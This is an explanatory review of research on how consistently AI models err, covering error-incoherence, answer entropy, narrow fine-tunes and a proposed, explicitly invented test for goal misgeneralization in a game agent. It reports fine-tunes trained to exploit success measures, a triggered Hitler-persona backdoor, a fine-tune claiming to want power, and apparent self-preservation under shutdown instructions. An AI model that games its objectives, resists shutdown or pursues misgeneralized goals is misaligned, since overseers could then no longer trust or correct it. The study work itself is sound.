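The score for a set of questions is the sum of the variance on each question divided by the total error. A model that makes exactly the same error every time scores 0. A model scores 1 or close to it if its typical answer is right and it errs only when it departs from that answer.

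The calculation is easiest to follow for coding, where a program either passes a test or fails it. Suppose a model writes a program 20 times and 8 of the attempts pass. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.4 and the target is 1. Bias² is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, and variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. They add up to 0.6, which is the share of attempts that failed. Error-incoherence is variance's share of that total, 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.4.

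The method needs a definite target, so Hägele and colleagues mostly chose tasks that have one.

| Task | What the model had to do | Target |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer 5,700 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge | The correct option |
| GPQA | Answer difficult multiple-choice questions in science | The correct option |
| SWE-bench | Fix 500 problems in real software | Passing every test |
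| Model-Written Evals | Answer questions about matters such as being shut down | The option labelled as safe |
| Artificial task | Move step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function | The lowest point |

The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. All date from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Each model attempted each question or task at least 30 times. In the general-knowledge and science tests, the 30 attempts used ten different sets of sample questions in the prompt, with three answers for each set, so some of the variance may come from changes to the prompt rather than chance.

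### Longer reasoning

These models write out their reasoning before they answer. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them and found that error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. In the coding tasks, where they measured length by the number of actions instead, error-incoherence rose most steeply for o3-mini, which started from the lowest level. Length also predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

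Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers split each model's answers to the same question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) offers an explanation unrelated to the models, which is that on many questions a long argument can plausibly justify more of the options than a short one. Causation could also run the other way, if a model that happens to become confused takes longer to answer.

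Deliberately giving models more room to reason is a better test of what longer reasoning causes. Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence on the science questions for every model except Sonnet 4. So an unusually long piece of reasoning may be a sign that the answer is unreliable, but these results don't show that asking a model to think longer makes its errors more erratic.

The link with reasoning length may also be specific to this kind of consistency. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether a model's probabilities fit together. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning if turnout is high and a 20% chance if it is low, and rates high and low turnout equally likely. Its overall estimate should be 45%. The two models whose probabilities fit together best reasoned the least, at about 400 and 500 tokens per answer. Within single models, the correlation between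 incoherence and reasoning length ranged from −0.22 to +0.25.

### Larger models

The results on model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy. Gemma 3 followed the same pattern on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not.

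For the artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves towards the lowest point. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

In this experiment, however, "variance" measures scatter across 4,096 different starting points rather than across repeated runs from the same one. The models always produced their most likely output, so repeating a run would give the same result. Suppose a model always stops one unit short of the target, whichever side it starts from. If the starting points are spread evenly around the target, its final positions average out to the target. Its bias is then zero and all its error is variance, even though it consistently follows a wrong rule.

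*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) argues that the results on model size are mixed at best and lean against the claim that larger models are more incoherent. It points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent", which seems fair.

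### Nineteen right answers and one wrong one

In October 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. When a model's most common answer is right, the formula counts nearly all its error as variance, however rarely the model is wrong.

In the standard multiple-choice tests, each answer is a single letter. The formula treats it as a prediction that gives the chosen letter almost all the probability and each other letter about one in a trillion. A wrong answer then adds 27.6 to the error, since −ln(10⁻¹²) ≈ 27.6. To find the average answer, the formula multiplies the predictions together and takes a root (the geometric mean) instead of adding them up. This exaggerates small majorities. If 19 answers out of 20 agree, the average gives the other answer a probability of only about one in 60 billion. So, to a close approximation:

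- Error = 27.6 × the share of answers that are wrong
- Variance = 27.6 × the share that differ from the most common answer
- Bias² = the rest of the error

The table applies this to two imaginary models that each answer a question 20 times. The first is right 19 times, and the second gives the same wrong answer 19 times and is right once.

| | 19 right, 1 wrong | 19 identical wrong, 1 right |
|---|---|---|
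| Error | 1.38 | 26.25 |
| Bias² | 0 | 24.87 |
| Variance | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Error-incoherence | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Answers that differ from the most common one | 5% | 5% |
| Pairs of answers that disagree | 10% | 10% |

The two models are equally consistent in their answers, but one gets the highest possible score for error-incoherence and the other gets nearly the lowest. Graham and colleagues found similar oddities when they ran invented answers through the original code. Nine answers spread evenly over three options scored 0.940. When four of the nine answers were right and the other two options got three and two, the score rose to 0.997.

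The geometric mean is only part of the problem. On a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. If a model passes with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and the error is 1 − *p*, and dividing the first by the second gives *p*. The model in the coding example that passed a test 40% of the time therefore had an error-incoherence of 0.4, and one that passes 95% of the time scores 0.95.

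Over many questions, Graham and colleagues show that error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose two models answer ten questions 20 times each:

- The weaker model is right 16 times out of 20 on five questions, and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other five. It departs from its usual answer 20 times and is wrong 120 times, so it scores 20/120 ≈ 0.17.
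- The stronger model is right 18 times out of 20 on the first five questions and always right on the rest. It departs from its usual answer 10 times and is wrong 10 times, so it scores 1.

The stronger model changes its answer half as often, but its error-incoherence is six times as high because it no longer makes consistent errors. The few errors it still makes are all inconsistent.

Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the reported trend with size. They reanalysed the original data from Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with four other measures:

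- the entropy of the answers, a measure of spread;
- how often two answers to the same question disagree;
- how often an answer differs from the model's most common one;
- how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right.

On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family. The same was true on the science questions. This is strong evidence that the larger models in these families gave more consistent answers, including on hard questions.

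The objection is weaker against the finding about reasoning length. Models were less accurate on questions that made them reason longer, and lower accuracy tends to reduce error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose on those questions. When Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question by length, accuracy hardly differed, so a difference in accuracy probably doesn't explain the pattern there.

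### What error-incoherence is good for

Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher on the original study, had already answered part of this objection in a reply to an earlier critic. Sohl-Dickstein explains there that error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which is separate from how many errors the model makes and how consistent it is when it succeeds. Sohl-Dickstein also accepts that a broken model that gives the same output to every input would count as highly coherent. Another researcher on the study concedes in the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the word "coherence" caused confusion, and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

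On this reading, a model that is right 19 times out of 20 correctly scores 1, since its errors are all departures from what it usually does. This makes the measure useful in practice, because if a model's error-incoherence is high, asking it several times and combining the answers should help a lot. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the science questions, and variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers. A majority vote would remove the error from the first model in the table, but it would remove the only right answer from the second. Combining answers also works only where a model can try again, and many actions in the world can't be undone.

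The step from bias to wrong goals is harder to defend, because consistency shows only that an error isn't random. Hägele and colleagues treat consistent errors as the sign of a system pursuing the wrong goal, and suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents. But a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may just lack the relevant knowledge. The method also assumes that the answer key is correct, so if the key is wrong, a model that consistently gives the right answer is counted as biased.

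*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* asks why anyone should feel safer with a model that has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this would be a much better position, because the model's bad behaviour would be less likely to add up to anything over time. His reply is reasonable if the test includes the situations that matter. But if an agent like the one in CoinRun were tested only on levels with the coin at the end, it might fail only when it ran into an enemy. Those failures could vary from one attempt to the next, and neither the failures nor the successes would show that the agent was ignoring the coin.

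### Varying answers from a consistent model

A model can also give conflicting answers without being confused about anything. Graham and colleagues identify two common causes, ambiguity and indifference.

An ambiguous question has more than one reasonable reading. "What is half of six plus four?" could mean half of ten, which is 5, or four more than half of six, which is 7. A model that gives each answer ten times out of 20 may still be good at arithmetic, and a clearer question would remove the variation. Instructions can also be ambiguous. Some models that were given a task and also told to allow a shutdown behaved in a way that looked like self-preservation, but this largely disappeared once the instructions made clear which demand came first.

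When a model has no preference but has to choose, its answers vary. Researchers have asked models which country's citizens to save, and have treated how often a model picks each country as a sign of how much it values those citizens' lives. Graham and colleagues point to a later experiment that added a neutral option, which GPT-4o chose in every comparison. When models had to pick a country, weak associations with the countries' names may have produced what looked like a set of values.

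Sometimes variation is the best strategy. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* notes that ideal players of many games choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always made the same choice would be easy to beat.

### Twenty answers to each of 175 questions

Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that are either high-stakes or have a clear answer, to rule out ambiguity and indifference as far as possible. One asks whether it is okay to keep the cash from a lost wallet and post the wallet back to its owner. Others concern medical emergencies, what the model would do if it could copy itself out of its developers' control, and which tools it has. The model can answer in its own words, and if it says every time that a question is unclear, that counts as a consistent position.

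Each model answered each question 20 times. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read all 20 answers together and sorted them into groups. Two answers belong in different groups if, as Graham and colleagues put it, "no single agent could sincerely stand behind both". They then calculate the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in each group, and the unit is the nat. The measure depends only on the sizes of the groups:

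| How the 20 answers divide | Entropy (nats) | Equivalent number of equally common positions |
|---|---|---|
| All compatible | 0 | 1 |
| 19 and 1 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.69 | 2 |
| All incompatible | 3.00 | 20 |

Unlike error-incoherence, entropy gives the same score to 19 right answers and one wrong as to 19 wrong answers and one right.

Graham and colleagues tested 16 general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5. Their average spread was 0.06 nats. A model would get this score if it gave one stray answer in 20 on 30% of the questions and never contradicted itself on the others. Each model held a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

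These results don't show that such models are coherent in general, and Graham and colleagues don't claim they do. They admit that the questions they count as clear resemble those that companies already train models to answer consistently. Twenty answers can also miss rare behaviour. If a model contradicts itself once in 100 answers, there is an 82% chance that 20 answers will include no contradiction. Most of the models answered with reasoning switched off, so the study provides little evidence about long reasoning on hard problems, where Hägele and colleagues found the most variance.

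### Can the judge be trusted?

The scores depend on how one language model groups the answers, so Graham and colleagues checked this judge's reliability. They had it sort every set three times, with the answers in a different order each time. On a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance, its sortings scored 0.90. The spread for a single set typically varied by only 0.04 nats across the three sortings. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with the judge almost as well as the judge agreed with itself, scoring 0.85.

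The third check used 87 sets of artificial answers for which the correct groups were known. Some sets had the same opinion in different languages, and others contained a single conflicting answer among 20. The judge sorted all of them correctly. This is good evidence that it can find a clear contradiction, though real answers are often less clear than artificial ones.

The last check replaced the judge with a program that grouped answers by text similarity. The program found more than one group in 95% of the sets that the judge had split. But it made 6.3 groups per set on average, while the judge made 1.5. A method that splits sets so readily would agree with most of the judge's splits even if many of them were wrong, so this check adds little evidence that the splits were right.

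### Fine-tunes that contradict themselves

The study's clearest result concerns narrow fine-tunes, models that researchers have trained further on one small kind of data. Safety researchers often use them as stand-ins for dangerous AI, much as medical researchers use mice. Graham and colleagues made several from GPT-4.1, using training data such as:

- programming answers with security flaws that the answers don't mention;
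- answers that exploit a stated measure of success instead of doing the task;
- individually harmless answers that together match the biography of Adolf Hitler;
- technical economics answers with a left-wing or right-wing slant.

Narrow fine-tuning raised the average spread of answers by 0.10 to 0.85 nats. The model fine-tuned on insecure code had an average spread of 0.89 nats, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions per question. When asked to describe itself, GPT-4.1 gave compatible answers all 20 times, while the insecure-code model gave five incompatible identities.

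This matters because researchers usually report how often a fine-tuned model gives bad answers, and that rate doesn't show whether its behaviour on a given question is predictable. A model that answers badly 40% of the time may always do so on 40% of the questions and never on the rest. Its spread is then zero, and it may be following a rule. But it may instead answer badly 40% of the time on every question, which gives a spread of 0.67 nats.

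A new question overturned the diagnosis of the biography fine-tune. Earlier researchers had asked the model about its own name, parents and birthplace, and concluded that it had adopted Hitler's persona. Graham and colleagues found that it often answered "Hitler" when asked who it was, but was equally likely to do so when a user asked "Who am I?" A model with a stable persona should distinguish itself from the user, so "it brings up Hitler in many contexts" is a better description. The earlier questions were all about the model, so they could not have shown which description was right.

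### Lost skills and ordinary data

Some of these fine-tunes had also become worse at arithmetic. On a test of 1,319 school word problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94%. The insecure-code fine-tune scored 78%, and the one trained to exploit measures of success scored 74%. These were also the two most incoherent fine-tunes, so general damage to the models might explain some of their contradictions.

Lost arithmetic ability probably doesn't explain most of the contradictions. The biography fine-tune scored 95% on arithmetic but was still incoherent. Graham and colleagues also trained a version of the insecure-code model on longer answers that included reasoning. Its arithmetic recovered to 93%, but its spread fell only from 0.89 to about 0.62 nats. A model can therefore do school arithmetic as well as before and still contradict itself far more often.

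Adding ordinary data worked better. When half the training examples for the economics fine-tunes were harmless examples on other subjects, their spread returned to the level of the original model. This is promising, but it comes from only a few trials, and the economics fine-tunes were not the most incoherent. The result would also be less useful if the ordinary data weakened the models' political slant, because they may then have become consistent mainly by becoming more like GPT-4.1.

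The researchers trained the biography model on existing data that was mostly ordinary, with the Hitler answers appearing only after a certain trigger. The model still confused itself with the user when the trigger was present. Ordinary data may therefore sometimes limit when the contradictions appear without removing them.

### Do the varying answers share one source?

Error-incoherence and entropy don't show why answers vary. Suppose a model that can't borrow from zero answers 305 − 117 with 198 ten times and 98 ten times, and another model gives the same answers equally often, but for two unrelated reasons. Both models have an entropy of 0.69 nats and an error-incoherence of 0.5. The first model has one stable gap, like a child who gets past the same impasse with different repairs. Filling that gap should correct both answers.

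*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) similarly argues that error-incoherence groups together at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. Entropy has the same limitation. It shows that a fine-tuned model's answers take several positions, but it doesn't show whether one confusion or many produced them.

Graham and colleagues took a step towards finding a source of the spread in a model's answers. They asked each of 20 factual questions in three ways, for example neutrally, with a hint that the user hoped for "yes", and with a hint that the user hoped for "no". They then separated the spread within each wording from the extra spread that appeared when they pooled all three. If a model always told users what they hoped to hear, its answers would vary between wordings but not within any one wording, and that simple rule would explain all the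 spread.

By contrast, when the fine-tunes' answers had much spread, most of it occurred within a single wording. This counts against the rule that the answer follows the hint, at least as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out a shared source unrelated to the wording.

When Graham and colleagues asked the insecure-code fine-tune about unintended goals, it sometimes said that it wanted power and sometimes that it broke rules to do good. They speculate that the original model's training towards harmless behaviour is still active and mixes with the new tendencies, so that it sometimes gives noble reasons for bad behaviour. If so, this one conflict could explain many of the contradictions, but they did not examine the model's internals to check.

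A tester who suspects that different wrong answers come from one missing fact or step could supply it and ask the questions again. The errors should all disappear if they share that cause, and some should remain if they have separate causes. Wen and colleagues came close to this test in their addition experiments, where supplying the true carry corrected most of the wrong digits.

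## A worked test for a wrong goal in a trained agent

No published study seems to have put a trained AI agent through all the steps that researchers developed to diagnose errors in children's arithmetic. AI researchers have used many of the steps separately. Langosco and colleagues, for example, built game levels where two rules lead an agent to different places. The procedure here combines such steps, but it is only a proposal, and the agent and its results are invented.

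Suppose a neural-network agent has learned to play a platform game. In training, it always started at the left of a level, and the only reward was a coin at the right end. Every level also had dead-end side branches. The agent now gets the coin in 85% of such levels and ends up in a side branch in the rest. Its developers want to know where it will go when the coin is somewhere else, and whether a failure would come from a wrong goal, a fixed habit or a lack of skill.

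They could proceed in five steps:

1. List the features that always went together in training.
2. Turn each feature into a rule that predicts exactly where the agent will finish.
3. Build levels on which the rules predict different endpoints.
4. Decide how much random error to allow.
5. Run the agent on new levels that played no part in the earlier steps.

### Levels with four dead ends

The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so the developers write two possible rules, "get the coin" and "go to the right end". A vaguer description, such as "the agent doesn't care much about the coin", would fit almost any failure.

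Each test level is a crossroads. The agent starts in the middle and can reach four dead ends, one of them at the far right. The coin is in one of the other three, and the remaining two are empty. Suppose every run ends at one of the four.

The dead ends in a crossroads level keep the agent from passing the coin on its way to anywhere else. In the distinguishing levels of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an agent with the wrong goal can score badly but doesn't have to. That is enough for training but not for a test. If two equally short routes led to the right-hand end and one passed the coin, an agent heading right might collect the coin by accident.

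The developers also need to know whether the agent could get the coin in these unfamiliar levels. Using Shah and colleagues' definition of capability, they can copy the agent, reward the copy for getting the coin in some crossroads levels, and see how quickly it learns. If the copy soon gets the coin 85% of the time, the original has the necessary skills by that definition. The developers can still test the original unchanged, because they retrained only the copy.

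### Forty new levels

Before the test, the developers fix a noise model, which is an assumption about how often an agent that follows a rule will still end up somewhere else. The agent strayed in 15% of its training levels, so they assign a probability of 0.85 to the endpoint that a rule predicts and 0.05 to each of the other three. They also include a third hypothesis, that the agent chooses at random and reaches each endpoint with probability 0.25.

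They run 40 new levels. The agent goes to the right-hand end 34 times, to the coin twice, and to the other two endpoints four times in all. If the levels are independent, the probability of these results under a rule is

0.85^(correct predictions) × 0.05^(wrong predictions)

| Hypothesis | Correct predictions | Calculation | Probability of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the right end | 34 | 0.85³⁴ × 0.05⁶ | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
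| Get the coin | 2 | 0.85² × 0.05³⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Choose at random | None in particular | 0.25⁴⁰ | 8.3 × 10⁻²⁵ |

All three numbers are tiny because any exact series of 40 endpoints is improbable, so only the ratios matter. "Go to the right end" makes the results about 7.5 × 10¹³ times as probable as random choice does. Each level where the agent went right multiplied this ratio by 0.85/0.25 = 3.4, and each exception divided it by 5. The six exceptions together reduced it by a factor of 15,625, but it still strongly favors the rule. "Get the coin" makes the results much less probable than random choice does, because a random agent would have got the coin about ten times.

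When developers have no good estimate of the noise, they can average over every possible noise level from 0 to 1, as Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) did in *Agents and Devices*. Here that would reduce the advantage of "go to the right end" over random choice only slightly, to about 10¹³. But it would also make "get the coin" look 28 times better than random choice, because with enough noise, an agent that avoids the coin counts as an extremely unreliable coin-seeker. The developers can prevent this by allowing only noise levels at which the predicted endpoint is the most likely one.

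### Rules that nobody listed

The factor of 10¹⁴ is evidence against random choice, but not against rules that the developers left off the list. Suppose a lamp hung at the right-hand end of every training level, and the designers copied it into the test levels. "Go to the lamp" would then make the same 40 predictions as "go to the right end", so the results would be equally probable under both rules. Another thousand levels with the lamp in the same place would not distinguish them.

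A rule that isn't on the list could also fit better. If it predicted all 40 endpoints, including the six exceptions, the results would be 17⁶, or about 24 million, times as probable under it as under "go to the right end". For example, the agent might turn back whenever a certain enemy stands in the corridor, and that enemy might have appeared in exactly those six levels. The developers should look for such patterns, but they then need new levels to test any they find.

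Someone who searches long enough will always find a rule that fits. The extreme case is a list of the 40 endpoints, which fits perfectly but predicts nothing about the next level. There are 4⁴⁰ possible lists. If we treat them all as equally likely beforehand, the average probability they give to the results is exactly 0.25⁴⁰, the same as random choice, so finding the one list that fits perfectly is no evidence against random choice. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, discuss the same problem for goals, since we can invent a peculiar goal to match any behaviour. They suggest either penalising complicated goals or considering only goals about the state of the world rather than the agent's own actions.

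A more ordinary search is less likely to mistake random choices for a rule. If the developers tried a million rules on an agent that really chose at random, the chance that any of them would beat random choice by a factor of 7.5 × 10¹³ would be at most 1 in 75 million. But many of those rules will make nearly the same predictions, so the developers may well report the wrong one.

A better second test would use four different dead ends, one with the lamp, one with the coin, one farthest from the start, and one at the right-hand end. Each of the four rules would then predict a different endpoint on every level.

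Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology*, describe a dispute in animal research that lasted for decades because nobody had run a test of this kind. Animals that have received shocks they can't escape later fail to escape shocks they could. One theory is that they have learned that their actions make no difference. Another is that passivity is the normal response to long shocks, and that having control suppresses it. Both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment until Amat and colleagues used rats that could end the shocks and silenced the part of the brain through which control was supposed to work. The first theory predicted that these rats would later behave like other rats that had had control, and the second predicted that they would be passive, which they were. Schulz and Scheuber recommend planning experiments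 on AI in the same way, by naming the rival explanations first and then choosing an intervention for which they predict different results.

### Do the remaining errors share a cause?

Suppose the developers now retrain the agent with coins in many places, and it gets the coin in 90% of new levels. The remaining errors may be slips, or they may come from one gap in what the agent has learned, such as never turning back for a coin behind it.

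To find out, the developers build 100 pairs of matched levels. The two levels in a pair have the coin in the same position relative to the start and require the same jumps, but they differ in scenery and other details that shouldn't matter. The agent fails on ten levels in each half of the test. If these failures were independent, the expected number of pairs in which it failed twice would be

100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

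Suppose the agent fails both members of nine pairs. With ten failures in each half, an overlap of nine or more would happen by chance about once in 19 billion tests, so the failures are clearly connected.

Whether two levels match depends on the rules under test. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) made matched versions of grid mazes by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start and the goal. The language model they tested, GPT-OSS-20B, did about equally well on the original and changed mazes. For the platform agent, a mirror image would be a poor match, because "go right" predicts the opposite endpoint. Equal averages also can't show whether an agent struggles with the same mazes each time, so the developers should count pairs.

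Nine double failures still don't prove that the agent has a gap. Suppose ten of the 100 pairs contain a very long jump that the agent misses 95% of the time, and it fails other levels only once in 200 attempts. It would then fail about 10% of the levels in each half, and about nine pairs would fail twice (10 × 0.95² ≈ 9). These double failures would occur because some levels are much harder than others, even though the two failures in a pair are independent given the difficulty of its levels.

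The developers therefore have to predict both what the errors will be and where they will occur. If the agent can't turn back for a coin, it should fail only when the coin is behind it, and usually carry on to the right-hand end. If the long jump is the problem, it should fall into whatever lies below. Each failure has three possible wrong endpoints, so an agent choosing among them at random would match all 18 predictions for the nine pairs about once in 387 million tests.

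An agent with a gap might not always make the same error, just as a child who can't borrow from zero may try different repairs. The developers could allow for this by naming two acceptable wrong endpoints for each level in advance. Random errors would then match the prediction about once in 1,500 tests, so a match would still be fairly strong evidence, though much weaker than before. Allowing all three wrong endpoints would make the test useless, because any error would match.

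### Running the same level again

If an agent always takes the action it rates highest and the game has no random events, it will follow the same path every time it plays a level. Forty runs of one level are then one observation, so repeating a level can't replace building matched ones. A developer who counted the runs as 40 successes for "go to the right end" would report a factor of 3.4⁴⁰, about 2 × 10²¹, when the evidence supports a factor of only 3.4. Children who retook a test two days later could have forgotten a repair, but an agent whose network has not changed will behave exactly as before, so waiting between runs doesn't help.

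If the agent or the game does involve chance, repeated runs are useful. Schulz and Scheuber insist on comparing them because even identical copies of such a system may act differently. The runs show how much behaviour varies on the level tested, which is also the starting point for error-incoherence, but not what the agent would do on a different level. The variation may also come from the indifference that Graham and colleagues describe, since an agent midway between two coins could reasonably go to either.

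### A goal or a habit?

Even if "go to the right end" keeps predicting the agent's behavior well, the agent may only have a habit of pressing the button that moves it right. Psychologists test for this distinction in animals with reward devaluation, in which an outcome stops being rewarding. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of moving the water in a maze. If a rat soon stops going to the old location, researchers take this as evidence of a goal, because a rat acting from habit would keep going there.

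This test is hard to use on an agent that no longer learns. The rat can find out that the water is gone, but the platform agent can't find out that the right-hand end has lost its value unless something on the screen shows it. The agent might therefore keep going there whether it had a goal or a habit.

Blocking the usual route is a better test, because the agent can see the obstacle. It also fits a definition that *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) takes from earlier work, in which agents are systems that would change their behaviour if they knew their decisions affected the world differently. In the new levels, a wall closes the corridor to the right, and a ladder to the left of the start leads up and over the wall.

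| Test level | Goal of reaching the right end | Habit of pressing right |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor open | Reaches the right end | Reaches the right end |
| Corridor closed, ladder available | Goes left, climbs over and reaches the right end | Keeps pushing against the wall |

The permeable wall in the CoinRun experiments could not separate the two, because it removed an obstacle instead of adding one.

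An agent that pushes against the wall may be unable to use ladders. The developers can again train a copy briefly, this time with a reward for reaching the right-hand end of blocked levels. If the copy learns almost at once, the original probably had the skill and didn't use it. If the copy needs thousands of levels, the test provides little evidence about goals.

Success isn't conclusive either, because an agent that often met walls and ladders in training could have a second habit, "at a wall, look for a ladder". The developers should try detours that the agent has never needed, such as a switch that opens a door or a platform that moves away from the goal before turning back. Explaining each new success by habit requires adding another habit to the list, while a single goal predicts them all.

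### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison of descriptions into a calculation, which Langosco and colleagues later used to define goal misgeneralization. In Orseau and colleagues' experiment, a triangle moved around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" chose each move based only on its last move and the kind of square ahead. An "agent" tried to reach one of the balloons, with some random errors. The method gives the device and agent explanations equal probability at the start, then compares how well they predict the path. The scores are again negative logarithms, so lower is better.

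| The triangle's path | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The slow route to the balloon still counts as an agent's path, because a simple device would be unlikely to get somewhere so hard to reach. A short rule about turning predicts the path of the triangle following the walls much better than saying that it "wants" to avoid them.

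The random path exposes a weakness in the method, which assumes that every path comes from an agent or a device and gives this one a 92% probability of coming from a device. Pure random choice among four directions would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, making the path about 20 times as probable as it is under the device explanation. The developers of the platform agent should therefore keep random choice on their list of explanations, and should be able to conclude that none of the explanations is good.

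Another path started towards one balloon, then turned towards a different one. It scored 64.5 as a device and 92.1 as an agent with a single goal, so the method would have classified it as a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change goals occasionally, the agent score improved to 30.3. DEBUGGY had a similar difficulty with children who changed bugs during a test.

When Langosco and colleagues applied the method to goal misgeneralization, they wrote the policies themselves instead of training them. This was a sensible way to check the formula because they knew the right diagnosis in advance, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on a trained network.

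### Measures of goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system's behaviour is directed at a goal. MacDermott and colleagues compare how well a goal predicts each decision with how well random choice predicts it:

average of [ln P(decision | goal) − ln P(decision | random choice)]

The measure uses the amount of noise at which the goal best predicts the agent's behaviour. For a mouse that can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the measure is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

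The platform agent scores 0.80 per level for the right-hand end, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four options. Multiplying 0.80 by 40 levels gives 32, the natural logarithm of the factor of 10¹⁴. The measure therefore expresses the same evidence per decision, and it likewise misses goals that aren't listed. The agent also scores 0.14 for the coin, because the measure counts avoiding something as a way of being directed at it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that adding a minus sign to such scores would prevent this confusion.

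They also found that an agent's score for its intended goal falls when that goal is easier to achieve, because success is then weaker evidence that the agent is trying to achieve it. When they used an algorithm to search for the goal, the score stayed high. The agent had been heading for the nearest of several rewarded squares, so a narrower goal described its behaviour better than the intended one.

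Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from ability. They ask how much of its ability a system uses:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

The platform agent got the coin in 5% of the crossroads levels, random choice would get it in 25%, and the briefly trained copy got it in 85%. The agent's goal-directedness towards the coin is therefore (0.05 − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25) = −0.33. Its goal-directedness towards the right-hand end is 1, if 85% is also the best it can do there. An agent that reached the coin 5% of the time because it couldn't climb would have a much lower best score, so its failure would not count as a lack of goal-directedness.

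Everitt and colleagues used this measure on language models available in early 2025. The models had to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. Most of them estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but took fewer measurements when it was one part of building a tower. An alternative measure was the number of times a model repeated a measurement, but language models can get stuck repeating themselves, so a high count could reflect either persistence or habit.

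Arghal and colleagues also trained a classifier to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's internal map of a maze from its activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the reconstructed map. Many of the model's errors may therefore come from a poor map rather than a wrong goal. Some of this agreement could be luck, since a wrong map will sometimes make a wrong move look right. The classifier also identified only about 70% of the squares correctly, and changing the activations at a single layer didn't change the model's moves.

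Their behavioural tests found a different kind of weakness. When the maze contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys usually matter. The model succeeded every time in mazes with locked doors, so a developer who tested only those mazes would not have noticed the weakness.

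Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, partly because goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. This is a good reason not to claim that the platform agent's one true goal is the right-hand end, but it matters less for predicting where the agent will go. If two descriptions of its goal predict the same behavior in every situation it could meet, the developers don't need to choose between them. If the predictions differ in some situation, the developers can turn that situation into a test level.

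### One agent or the training method?

Forty levels test one agent, but agents trained from different random starting points, or "seeds", may learn different rules. To make a claim about the training method, the developers need to train several agents with different seeds and count each agent as one observation, however many levels it plays. If ten out of ten agents go to the right-hand end, the method clearly tends to produce this result, but some seeds could still produce coin-seeking agents. Even if a quarter of all seeds did, there would be about a 6% chance of finding none in a sample of ten.

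A claim about the cause needs a control group. Schulz and Scheuber recommend comparing a trained system with one with the same history except for the suspected feature. Here, the control agents would train on the same levels for the same time, but with the coin in varied places. Comparing the agent with an untrained network would show that training made a difference, but not that the coin's position did.

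### An agent that recognises the test

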